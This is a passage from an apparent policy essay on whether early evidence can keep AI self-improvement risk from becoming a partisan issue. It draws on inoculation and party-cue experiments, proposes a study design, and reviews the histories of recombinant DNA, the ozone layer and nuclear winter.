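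Hoes called the catastrophic scenarios "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay by a writer who takes those scenarios seriously, objects to the phrase but points out that any bias it reveals would have run against the finding. The experiments do not settle the critics' whole complaint, which was partly about where politicians and funders direct their attention. It is harder for a legislature to pass two laws than for a voter to worry about two things at once. For voters, though, the result is fairly strong evidence that a campaign about RSI would not have to compete with one about jobs or discrimination.

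Messages about existential risk might struggle to attract supporters. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages with 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme, while jobs and children were the strongest. Some of these researchers work for advocacy groups that want to mobilise the public, so they have a practical reason to find out which message works, but also a stake in the result. Their finding is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's, because a headline can make people more worried about catastrophe and still give them less reason to act than a threat to their own job would. Campaigners who focus on jobs and children may win stronger AI laws without persuading anyone that recursive self-improvement (RSI) is likely. Voters who joined them over jobs would have no particular reason to stay if employment held up.

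Polling by the AI Policy Institute suggests that support for safety rules holds up under some changes of wording. In its June poll, voters chose mandatory safety and security standards in every question that included them, whatever the alternatives, and overriding state AI laws was the least popular proposal. But an advocacy group wrote all the versions, and changing the alternatives in a question is a much milder test than having a trusted politician argue against the rules.

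Another experiment may provide some evidence about the president's cue, although it was designed to vary identity rather than party cues. According to its public registration, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* ran from 21 August to 1 November 2026. Participants state what they expect from AI, then reflect on it from the standpoint of an identity that the researchers assign at random, such as their economic one. They also divide $100 between four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. If enough people took part before and after 14 September, the researchers could compare Republicans who answered before Trump's posts with those who answered after them. But the researchers did not randomly assign participants to dates, so, as with the polls, it would be difficult to isolate the effect of the posts.

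## Experiments on whether acting first prevents division

Researchers can test whether timing matters by giving some people a message before an attack on the evidence and others the same message after it. A pre-emptive warning, or inoculation, tells people about a misleading argument before they encounter it, and a correction comes afterwards. Most of these experiments are about energy or climate change and last a month at most, so they are only indirect evidence about AI.

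### The same message before and after an attack

Bolsen and Druckman (2015), in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, asked each of 2,484 Americans about either fracking, which extracts oil and gas from rock, or the use of carbon nanotubes to turn sunlight into electricity. Few people knew much about either technology.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into six groups. One group read nothing, and another read about a published study favourable to the technology. The other four read about the same study, followed by a passage saying that politics nearly always colours scientific work and that it was unclear what to believe. One of these four had first read a warning that a consensus of scientists favoured the technology and that people should not politicise it. Another read nearly the same words afterwards, as a correction. A third also received the correction, but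 the researchers had told its members at the start to be even-handed and to expect to justify their opinions.

The table shows the share of each group that supported the technology. The figures in brackets show how far average support on a seven-point scale differed from that of people who read nothing.

| What people read | Support fracking | Support nanotubes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 22% |
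| The study | 95% (+2.14) | 94% (+2.26) |
| The study and the political passage | 4% (−1.75) | 17% (−1.40) |
| A warning, then the study and the passage | 95% (+1.79) | 95% (+1.59) |
| The study and the passage, then a correction | 20% (−0.05) | 32% (+0.20) |
| The same, after a request to be even-handed | 85% (+0.95) | 76% (+0.80) |

The warning preserved most of the study's effect, while the correction only brought people back to roughly where they would have been if they had read nothing. The difference between the two was 1.84 points for fracking and 1.39 for nanotubes. The order of the messages should not matter to a strict Bayesian, so these participants were probably reasoning in some other way. Bolsen and Druckman think people form an opinion from the first message and then defend it. If so, whoever speaks first has an advantage, whether or not they are right. The researchers told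 participants afterwards that the consensus mentioned in the warning was debatable.

The percentages make the effects look larger than they are. People who know nothing about a technology tend to choose the middle of the scale, so a modest shift in their answers turns many of them into supporters. Participants also answered in the same survey in which they read the passages, with little other information to go on. The political passage named no party or politician, and the researchers reported overall support for each technology, not the partisan gap.

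The experiment also suggests that early warnings have a drawback. Between 56% and 73% of people who read the political passage without a warning or an effective correction asked for more information about the technology, compared with 7% to 9% of those who read only the favourable study. The warning also made people less likely to ask, so it may leave them more confident but less inclined to check.

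### Warnings about climate misinformation

In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) asked 2,167 Americans what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, before and after showing them various messages. One message gave the figure as 97%. Another was a real piece of misinformation, a petition supposedly signed by more than 31,000 American scientists, which denied that there was good evidence of catastrophic warming.

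Some participants read a warning between the two messages. The general version said that politically motivated groups try to make scientists seem divided. The detailed version added facts about the petition, for example that its signatories included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, and that fewer than 1% had a background in climate science.

The table shows how far each party's supporters changed their estimates, in percentage points.

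| What people read | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats' change minus Republicans' |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 97% message | +15.8 | +23.0 | −7.2 |
| The petition | −9.1 | −9.0 | −0.1 |
| The 97% message, then the petition | +0.6 | −8.0 | +8.6 |
| The same, with a general warning in between | +4.5 | +6.9 | −2.4 |
| The same, with a detailed warning in between | +11.1 | +10.8 | +0.3 |

Without a warning, the petition cancelled the message's effect on Democrats and left Republicans with lower estimates than they started with. With either warning, both parties' estimates rose by similar amounts. Few other experiments come as close to showing that acting early can prevent a partisan division. However, only 390 Republicans took part. If the researchers spread them evenly over the six groups, the 8.6-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points. The researchers also gave no one a warning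 after the petition, so the experiment shows that a warning helps but not that it has to come first.

The participants were also estimating what scientists believe, and their own beliefs about climate change hardly changed. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern among 10,527 people. Before reading the 97% message, participants underestimated the level of agreement by about 12 points on average. The message raised their estimates by 0.47 standard deviations, but it raised belief that humans cause climate change by only 0.10, belief that climate change is happening by 0.06 and worry by 0.05. The estimated effect on support for public action was 0.02, and the researchers found weak evidence that there was no effect.

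These figures mean that a randomly chosen person who read the message has roughly a 63% chance of giving a higher estimate of scientific agreement than a randomly chosen person who did not, where 50% would mean no effect. The person who read it has about a 53% chance of being more convinced that humans cause climate change, and about a 51% chance of being more supportive of public action.

The message did not polarise people. Right-leaning participants and those who distrusted climate scientists changed their estimates slightly more than others, probably because they started further from the true figure. But nobody disputed the message in this experiment, and in the American experiment the petition cancelled its effect.

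### How quickly the effects fade

An early message without a warning gives only partial protection. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which all participants saw the 97% message and half saw the petition a week later. Those who saw the petition then estimated scientific agreement at 83% on average, compared with 90% for the others.

The effects of warnings also fade. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025), Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues gave people a written warning about the same petition, then showed them the petition either immediately or about 8 or 29 days later. The warning's effect was 0.74 standard deviations at first, 0.38 after 8 days and 0.28 after 29 days, when the statistical evidence for any remaining effect was weak. Among people who reread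 the warning after about a week, the effect at 29 days was 0.48, although the researchers could not rule out that one warning worked as well as two.

How long protection lasts also depends on the format. Maertens and colleagues found that a video could still protect people after a month, but the effect of an online game fell from 0.78 to 0.24 in nine days and was no longer statistically significant. The best predictor of how long protection lasted was how much people remembered, rather than how motivated they were to resist. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier experiment in which a game's benefits disappeared within two months, but lasted for three when researchers tested people repeatedly.

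President Trump's posts in September came more than three months after Anthropic's June 2026 essay on RSI. If warnings about AI fade as fast as these did, one issued in June would have had little effect by September. Campaigners could repeat the warning, but after months of being warned about an opponent's argument, people might come to see the warnings as one more partisan message.

### Whether warnings make people doubt everything

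A warning can seem to work simply because it makes people more suspicious. Suppose someone rates the believability of true claims at 5 out of 7 and false ones at 4. After a warning, the ratings fall to 4.5 and 3.5. The person now finds false claims less believable, but is no better at telling them from true ones.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of two popular games and found that, when the true and false items were comparable, players became more likely to call any item false. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found instead that games and videos helped people tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more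 sceptical in general. This second analysis covers far more data, but Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote it, also co-wrote the 2017 climate experiment and the work on fading, so tests by other groups are especially useful. One such test in India, *Re-examining the bad news game*, found no overall change in accuracy or suspicion.

Other measures against misinformation may carry the same risk. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) studied fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These measures corrected some false beliefs but also made people more sceptical. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, suggests that some of the scepticism may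 come from how researchers design such studies, for example by including more false claims than true ones.

Careful wording may reduce the problem. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested several briefings on 749 Americans. The full version taught people 13 common persuasion techniques and reminded them that using one does not make a claim false. Belief in true claims did not fall. The gap between people's ratings of true and false claims grew by 0.42 points on unfamiliar topics, but the average increase across all topics was only 0.23 points and not statistically significant. The researchers also gave the lesson to language models prompted to answer as survey respondents. Without the reminder, one model's average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82.

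A warning about AI companies' exaggerated claims could therefore also make people doubt accurate information, such as an independent measurement that agrees with a company's claim. A reminder like the one Guo and colleagues used would be an easy precaution.

### Conversations that break the party pattern

Another approach is to weaken the link people make between a party and an opinion. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Kim, Seckin and colleagues had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans choose a political issue and discuss it with a chatbot for up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to present itself as a supporter of the participant's party or the other party, and to agree or disagree with the participant.

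The conversations reduced polarisation most when the chatbot's view was unexpected for its party. Beforehand, participants felt on average 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other. Compared with talking to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, talking to one from the other party that agreed with them reduced this gap by 5.3 points, mainly by making them feel warmer towards the other party. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them reduced it by 3.1 points, mainly by making them feel cooler towards their own party. Participants also saw the two parties as closer together on the issue, by 9.6 and 4.6 points respectively.

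Participants' own positions did not change, and almost all the effects had disappeared by a second survey at least four weeks later, which 82% of them answered. Democrats and Republicans could therefore come to dislike each other less while remaining just as far apart on AI policy. The method also relies on people already expecting the other party to disagree with them, so it is better suited to a dispute that has divided the parties than to one they have not yet taken up.

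### What carries over to AI

Experts still disagree about whether RSI will feed on itself and whether people could control the result, so campaigners can't truthfully claim a consensus on either question. They could report agreement on something narrower, such as evidence that AI is speeding up research at one company, but partial agreement may be less persuasive. Logemann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people supported environmental policies less when told that 80% of scientists agreed than when told that 98% did. Većkalov and colleagues found that telling people that 88% of experts also consider climate change a crisis added nothing to their worry or their support for action.

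Even when people hear that nearly all experts agree, the main effect is on what they think experts believe. A similar message about AI might lead Democrats and Republicans to agree on what researchers have reported, but not on whether the researchers are right.

Warnings raise a different difficulty because they need a known misleading argument. Climate researchers could name the petition and explain what was wrong with it, but in the dispute over RSI each side thinks the other is misleading the public. Trump's September posts worked much like a pre-emptive warning by telling his supporters to distrust the alarm before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. The company's defenders could just as easily warn people that politicians will call inconvenient evidence a hoax. These experiments don't suggest that only accurate warnings work.

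Existing distrust of a source may also have the same effect as a warning, long before anyone issues one. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* describes research in which a company's bad reputation led people to see its charitable giving as self-interested. People who already distrust AI companies may see Anthropic's disclosures as self-interested too.

A fairer warning would cover mistakes that either side could make. It might say that some people will quote only the top or bottom of METR's range of estimates, that a measured speed-up does not prove AI will escape control, and that a company's profit motive does not prove its figures false. People on both sides could help write it. Such a warning would resemble the general briefing that Guo and colleagues tested, so its effect would probably be modest.

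### An experiment that would test the claim directly

None of these experiments tests whether evidence narrows the partisan gap more when people see it before a party cue than after one, and whether the difference lasts. Little and Nunnari found no order effect for party endorsements, which is a reason to expect any difference to be small.

Because Trump has already given a cue on AI danger in general, researchers would need a narrower question that the parties have not taken up. They could ask how much of the research at leading AI companies is now done by AI, and whether those companies should have to publish the figure. Such questions may still exist, since in the survey behind *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), being on the left or the right did not strongly predict how people wanted AI regulated. A pilot survey could confirm that the partisan gap on the chosen question was under,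 say, five points.

The researchers would then record each participant's party and opinions and randomly assign participants to five groups. Everyone would attend two reading sessions, two weeks apart. One group would read the evidence in the first session and the cue in the second, and another would read them in the reverse order. The other three groups would read only the cue, only the evidence or neither, with unrelated articles in the remaining sessions.

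The evidence should be a real, independent measurement, summarised in a form that both a believer and a sceptic have approved. The cue should be real but little-known statements by members of Congress, in which one party's members accept the measurement and the other's accuse its source of bias. The accusation matters because a leader's disagreement alone did not make the evidence less persuasive in the experiment by Tappin and colleagues.

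Participants would answer the same questions after the second session, three months later and six months later. The researchers would ask whether they accepted the measurement, whether they supported the reporting rule and whether they trusted the source. They would also ask people to rate some unrelated true and false claims about AI, to check for general suspicion. The main result would be the difference between two partisan gaps:

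effect of timing = (A − B when evidence comes first) − (A − B when the cue comes first)

A is the percentage of people who accept the measurement in the party whose politicians accept it, and B is the percentage who accept it in the party whose politicians attack it. A negative result would support the early-evidence claim. The table uses invented percentage-point gaps to show how to interpret different results after three months.

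| Cue only | Cue, then evidence | Evidence, then cue | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 8 | Evidence narrows the gap only if it comes first |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | Evidence narrows the gap whenever it comes |
| 16 | 8 | 16 | Evidence works better as a reply to the cue |
| 16 | 16 | 16 | Evidence does not narrow the gap |

The later surveys are essential. Straight after the second session, the group that had just read the evidence might give it more weight simply because it was fresh. After three months, a two-week difference in how recently the groups read it should matter much less. If early evidence narrowed the gap at three months but not at six, it would have delayed the division without preventing it.

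The experiment would need roughly 12,500 people in its two main groups to detect a five-point effect of timing, under the assumptions used earlier for party cues. Adjusting for each person's earlier answers would cut this to about 6,400 if those answers had a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones. If 30% of participants dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit about 9,100, plus people for the three comparison groups. Detecting a ten-point effect would take only a quarter as many people. But if the effect faded as fast as that of the written climate warning, it would have to start at about 13 points to be 5 points after a month.

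This design tests only voters. To test how leaders react, researchers could randomly choose which state legislators to brief on the measurement before a relevant bill comes up, then compare what the two groups say about it and how they vote.

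## Warnings that did not divide the parties for long: recombinant DNA and the ozone layer

The experiments on timing and party cues lasted a few months at most, and none studied how leaders behave. Past disputes ran for years and involved real politicians, although nobody can rerun one without its early evidence to see what difference that evidence made. Two warnings from the summer of 1974 are among the most encouraging cases. Molecular biologists asked colleagues to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms, in case they created new diseases. Two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could thin the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. People fought bitterly over both warnings, but neither became a lasting test of party loyalty.

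### A pause on gene splicing

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists objected, and Berg postponed the experiment (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). Within two years, new enzymes had made it much easier to join DNA from different species, which allowed many more laboratories to attempt such work.

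In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to pause two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The signatories had no evidence that either kind had harmed anyone. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

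The following February, 133 molecular biologists met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with 16 journalists and four lawyers. Berg recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the precautions to it (quoted in Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, proposed biological containment, which meant breeding bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. On the last morning nearly everyone voted to resume most of the work under such rules and to keep a few experiments off limits. Four or five people voted against, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

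The participants had little data on most of the risks, so their vote was an agreement about how to proceed, not about how large the danger was. Someone who feared an epidemic and someone who thought that fear absurd could support the same rules, because the rules were meant to start strict and change as results came in.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the agreement into guidelines for the scientists it paid. An early draft was looser than the Asilomar statement, and the NIH's committee tightened it after 48 biologists signed a protest. The agency issued the final version in June 1976. It set four levels of physical containment, from the ordinary precautions of a hospital laboratory to airtight cabinets that scientists reached into through gloves (Talbot, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant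 DNA Research*).

### The quarrel reaches city hall

The NIH issued the guidelines on the day the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated, televised hearing on whether to ban the research at Harvard and MIT (Xconomy, *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*, 2015). The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had warned of a creation that "slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator" (The Harvard Crimson, *Testing 'God's Law'*). In July the council imposed a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed the two highest levels of containment, and later extended it by another three.

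TIME's *Doomsday* described scientists as "bitterly divided" and reported that Watson had called the critics "kooks" and "incompetents". His targets included George Wald, a fellow Nobel laureate who supported the efforts to ban the work at Harvard and MIT. The issue was now thoroughly politicised by de Wilde's definition, because it was prominent, had drawn in new actors and had split them into camps.

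The camps do not seem to have matched the parties. In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits, a Republican, and Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, wrote together to President Gerald Ford, asking him to make sure that all researchers, including those in private industry, followed the NIH guidelines. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, but none reached the floor of either house. Peterson attributes this partly to disagreement among the members and partly to lobbying by scientists, who wanted the NIH to stay in charge. Because there was no floor vote, there are no roll calls to show whether the parties would have split.

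In Cambridge the council referred the question to a review board of seven residents, including a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended in January 1977 that the research be allowed under the NIH guidelines with a few additions. The council agreed the next month. According to the National Library of Medicine, its ordinance required, for example, that laboratory technicians have representatives on the committees overseeing the work.

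The board ran no experiments, and it finished five months before the scientific meeting that did most to settle the safety question. The fiercest local dispute therefore cooled without decisive evidence. The board was independent, since its members had no research careers to protect. O'Connor and Weatherall suggested neutral reviewers like these for the dispute over Lyme disease.

### Testing the worst case

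In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to examine K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. They agreed that it was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. By then some of the scientists who had asked for the pause were changing their minds, and before the end of the year they were arguing that their fears had been exaggerated and that new laws were unnecessary.

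They could also point to more than 250 investigations without any sign of harm, but that record was weaker evidence than it sounds. If each investigation had the same independent chance of causing an accident, 250 without one would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance as high as about 1 in 80. The Falmouth judgement was more useful because it concerned the steps a disaster would require. Escaped bacteria would have to survive in someone's gut, and then either become dangerous themselves or pass their new DNA to another organism that could. The number of past experiments hardly mattered if K-12 could do neither.

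Two NIH virologists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, led a direct test of the second route. They chose polyoma, a virus that can cause tumours in rodents. It infects mice very easily, so the test had a good chance of showing whether bacteria could pass on a tumour virus. Their team spliced the virus's complete DNA into plasmids, small loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria, and put the plasmids into a weakened form of K-12. They gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection, then checked the animals' blood for antibodies, which would reveal an infection. They worked under the highest level of containment.

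The team also tested viral DNA by itself, because a negative result would mean little if the test could not detect an infection from it. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice. Injected DNA could still infect mice at doses between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram. Mice that ate micrograms of it, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

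The bacteria carrying the plasmids infected no mice by either route. In a parallel experiment, the team used a virus that attacks bacteria to carry the polyoma DNA. Some preparations containing two joined copies of the DNA did infect mice when injected. The technique could transmit a virus under artificial conditions, though far less efficiently than the virus could spread by itself.

These results appeared in March 1979, but the NIH had already relaxed its guidelines on 22 December 1978, lowering the required containment for most experiments and exempting the safest ones. The mouse experiments cannot have been the main public grounds for that decision, which owed more to the Falmouth meeting and to further meetings on viruses and plant diseases. The experiments did support later changes. Talbot says that risk-assessment experiments supplied part of the scientific case for the revisions,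 which the NIH made about every three months after 1978.

Critics thought the scientists had designed the test to reassure people. Grist quotes a planning meeting transcript in which one participant said "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology" and others worried that using known pathogens would be politically unwise. The article overstates its case when it says the disturbing results never reached a major journal, since the team reported in *Science* in 1979 that some injected material had infected mice. The complaint about design is fairer, because the experiment tested one weakened strain with one virus, and newspapers reported it as a verdict on the whole technique.

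The scientists' motives had also changed. In 1974 they were restricting their own work, which made the warning easy to believe. When they called for looser rules in 1977, they stood to benefit. Park and Thacher (1977) stressed this personal stake in *Dealing With Experts*, an article in the magazine of the radical group Science for the People. But no accident followed, and by 1983, after thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant DNA clones, nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard.

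### The questions Asilomar left out

Other critics objected to the scope of the Asilomar conference. The organisers asked how to do the experiments safely, but set aside biological weapons and the question of whether anyone should be doing such work at all. Berg drew up the final invitation list, mostly from researchers in the field. He invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to Science for the People, but Beckwith could not come, and the organisers turned down the junior colleague he suggested instead. Science for the People sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely by themselves, but the conference never formally discussed it. The group's *Gene Implantation* complained that the people judging the hazards were nearly all directors of research.

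According to Peterson, the organisers kept the question narrow because they feared that a wider argument would prevent them from agreeing on any guidelines, and that Congress would then impose sweeping restrictions that would be hard to reverse. Experiments could also help answer the narrow question, but they cannot show who ought to control a technology.

Narrowing the question let scientists agree, but people with other objections had to raise them elsewhere. A protest sign at the Cambridge hearing read "No recombination without representation!" Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's legacy is its approach to scientific self-regulation rather than its particular rules. The historian Luis Campos, in Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* (2026), sees today's debates over AI as raising the same question of who gets a say. He compares the two on public participation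 and does not claim that tests could settle the AI dispute as they helped to settle the one over recombinant DNA.

### The ozone layer from theory to treaty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, published their warning in June 1974. It concerned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers liked because they are stable and not toxic. Molina and Rowland reasoned that such stable gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone in two steps:

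Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

ClO + O → Cl + O2

The chlorine atom that enters the first reaction comes out of the second unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle thousands of times. A small amount of CFCs could therefore do a lot of damage, and because the gases last for decades, the damage would continue long after people stopped releasing them.

Manufacturers objected that the argument rested on laboratory chemistry and computer models, and that nobody had measured any loss of ozone caused by CFCs. Both points were true. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting the ozone layer. The company did not say what evidence would count, so its promise did not amount to a test agreed in advance.

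The United States nevertheless banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Officials had proposed the ban under Ford, a Republican, and completed it under Jimmy Carter, a Democrat. Spray cans were comparatively easy to regulate because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or to pumps. The ban did not cover refrigeration or most other uses.

Research over the next few years first strengthened the case and then weakened it. In 1976, a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that about 7% of the ozone would eventually be lost. Later panels raised the estimate to more than 16% in 1979 and lowered it to 2% to 4% in 1984. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which the diplomatic history group ADST describes as a simple framework for cooperation and research that contained very little about emissions.

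Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring, which the models had not predicted. The ozone hole proved that something was wrong, but researchers still disagreed about whether chlorine or a change in air movement had caused it. Formal negotiations on cutting CFCs began in December 1986, before researchers had settled the question.

### The argument inside the Reagan administration

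American conservatives did argue over ozone. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified records, shows that early in 1987 the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, led officials from several departments in reopening basic questions about the science and the cost of controls. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a strong treaty. A White House aide, Paul Gigot, asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified cutting CFCs, and warned that it might end up allied with Germany's Green Party. This was a familiar kind of motivated reasoning, in which people count a belief's other supporters as a reason to reject it.

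The Council of Economic Advisers, which had been sceptical of regulation, then calculated that freezing CFCs and cutting them by 20% would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits roughly 100 times the cost. A further 30% cut, the step Hodel's side most opposed, would prevent another 78,700 deaths, and the council judged that it was probably worth making too.

The estimates depended on the disputed theory, so they added no evidence that CFCs destroy ozone, but they could give an official who doubted the scientists a reason to accept the policy. If the benefits are 100 times the cost when the theory is right and zero when it is wrong, the controls are worth having as long as the theory has more than a 1% chance of being right.

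On 18 June, before a meeting with both camps, Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don’t have the answers." By 24 June he had approved every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. The National Security Archive calls his reason something of a mystery, but mentions the economic analysis, private lobbying by Secretary of State George Shultz, and the weakness of the administration's conservatives during the Iran-Contra scandal. Shultz's department had also argued that if the talks failed, courts would still force the EPA to restrict CFCs at home, which would hurt American companies but not their foreign competitors.

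The White House chose not to publicise the decision. Newspapers had reported in May that Hodel preferred hats and sunglasses to new controls, and the idea drew ridicule, but Republican voters never heard their president call the danger a hoax. He also did not publicly promote the treaty until it was finished.

Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs in stages. That month, NASA aircraft were flying from Chile into the ozone hole. As the planes entered the hole, chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) rose steeply just where ozone fell. The scientists announced these results two weeks after the signing. Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, later told a Senate committee that the treaty had imposed substantial costs to guard against "speculative future dangers".

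### Why neither dispute hardened

In both cases, people agreed on restrictions well before they had the best evidence.

| Date | What people agreed | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | A pause on two kinds of DNA experiment | No known case of harm |
| June 1976 | NIH guidelines | No direct test of the worst case |
| 1978 | American ban on most CFC spray cans | Chemistry and models, but no measured loss |
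| March 1985 | Vienna Convention, without limits on CFCs | The same, with lower estimates of the loss |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol | An ozone hole whose cause was disputed |
| 1988 | Unanimous approval by the US Senate | Aircraft measurements linking chlorine to the hole |

This timing counts against the claim that early evidence prevents polarisation. The mouse experiments came after Cambridge and Congress had finished most of their arguing, and the aircraft measurements came after the treaty. Evidence may still have prevented later conflict. The Senate voted once the cause of the ozone hole was clear, and in March 1988, after an international panel had found that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The Council of Economic Advisers is a better example of early evidence, since its members changed their minds before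 the parties had taken sides. It helped that they were Reagan's own economists, because his officials could not easily dismiss them as environmentalists.

The ozone warning did not divide the parties for long, in good part because substitutes were cheap. Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA at the time, told TIME that Reagan was especially supportive once it was clear that business agreed and that there was a market for alternatives. The United States later resisted giving up methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, because doing so would cost more. The science was much the same, and the chemical came under the same treaty and scientific panels, but American strawberry and tomato growers had no substitute they considered as good, and the United States sought exemptions for years.

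It also mattered that only a handful of companies made CFCs. Governments knew whom to regulate, and the largest companies could hope to profit from the replacements. Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, argues that the treaty served to impose on other countries a level of protection that the United States already enforced, which gave American industry a reason to accept it. Recombinant DNA had thousands of users, but most academic laboratories depended on federal grants, so the NIH could enforce its guidelines without a new law. It could not enforce them on private companies, but many complied voluntarily.

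In both disputes, the rules could be changed as new evidence came in. The NIH revised its guidelines every few months, and the countries in the Montreal Protocol adjusted its limits as scientific panels reported. Each side could accept a rule it disliked, expecting new evidence to change it. Panels could not produce agreement by themselves, though, as the National Academy's shifting estimates show. Visible harm cannot explain both cases. The ozone hole was frightening, and skin cancer was a familiar disease that Reagan himself had had, but the spray-can ban came seven years before anyone reported the hole, and the DNA dispute faded because no harm appeared.

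The last explanation is that American parties were less divided then. The letter from Javits and Kennedy, the spray-can ban under two presidents and the unanimous Senate vote all fit this. In CPR's *30 Years Ago, The Ozone Hole Wasn’t The Political Football* (2017), the atmospheric scientist Samuel Oltmans recalls resistance from manufacturers but says that ozone, unlike climate change, was never a "political litmus test". Yet Gigot's memo shows that the issue could already be seen in partisan terms in 1987, and some conservatives came to see it that way long afterwards. Physics Today's *Climate warriors skirmish in the media over ozone memories* quotes one website's charge that both ozone and climate involve "a lot of junk science hocus-pocus". By then the treaty was in force and industry had replaced most CFCs, so little policy still depended on the dispute over the science.

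## Warnings that divided the parties: nuclear winter and climate change

The warnings about gene splicing and the ozone layer led to rules that most of the people affected could accept, but two other warnings threatened more powerful interests. Nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from a nuclear war would block sunlight and chill the planet, challenged President Ronald Reagan's arms policy. Climate change implied giving up the fossil fuels that powered most of the economy. The dispute over nuclear winter mainly involved scientists and officials, and no long series of polls shows whether voters divided over it too. Voters did divide over climate change, although scientists had published substantial evidence nearly two decades earlier.

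### The 1983 forecast

In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that fires after a nuclear war could produce enough smoke to darken the sky. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then estimated how much the smoke would cool the ground, using models they had built to study volcanic eruptions. They published *Nuclear winter* in the journal *Science* on 23 December 1983. In many of their simulated wars, smoke and dust encircled the Earth within two weeks, daylight fell to a few per cent of normal, and land temperatures dropped to between −15 and −25 °C. They also found that exploding about 100 megatons over cities could bring freezing weather even in summer.

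Soot has this effect because it absorbs sunlight high in the air, before the light can warm the ground. The share of direct sunlight that gets through is

share of light = e^(−τ)

where τ, the optical depth, rises in proportion to the amount of soot overhead. If τ is 4, about 2% of direct sunlight reaches the ground, and if τ is 2, about 14% does. Halving the soot therefore lets through seven times as much light, so the forecast depended heavily on how much smoke the fires would produce.

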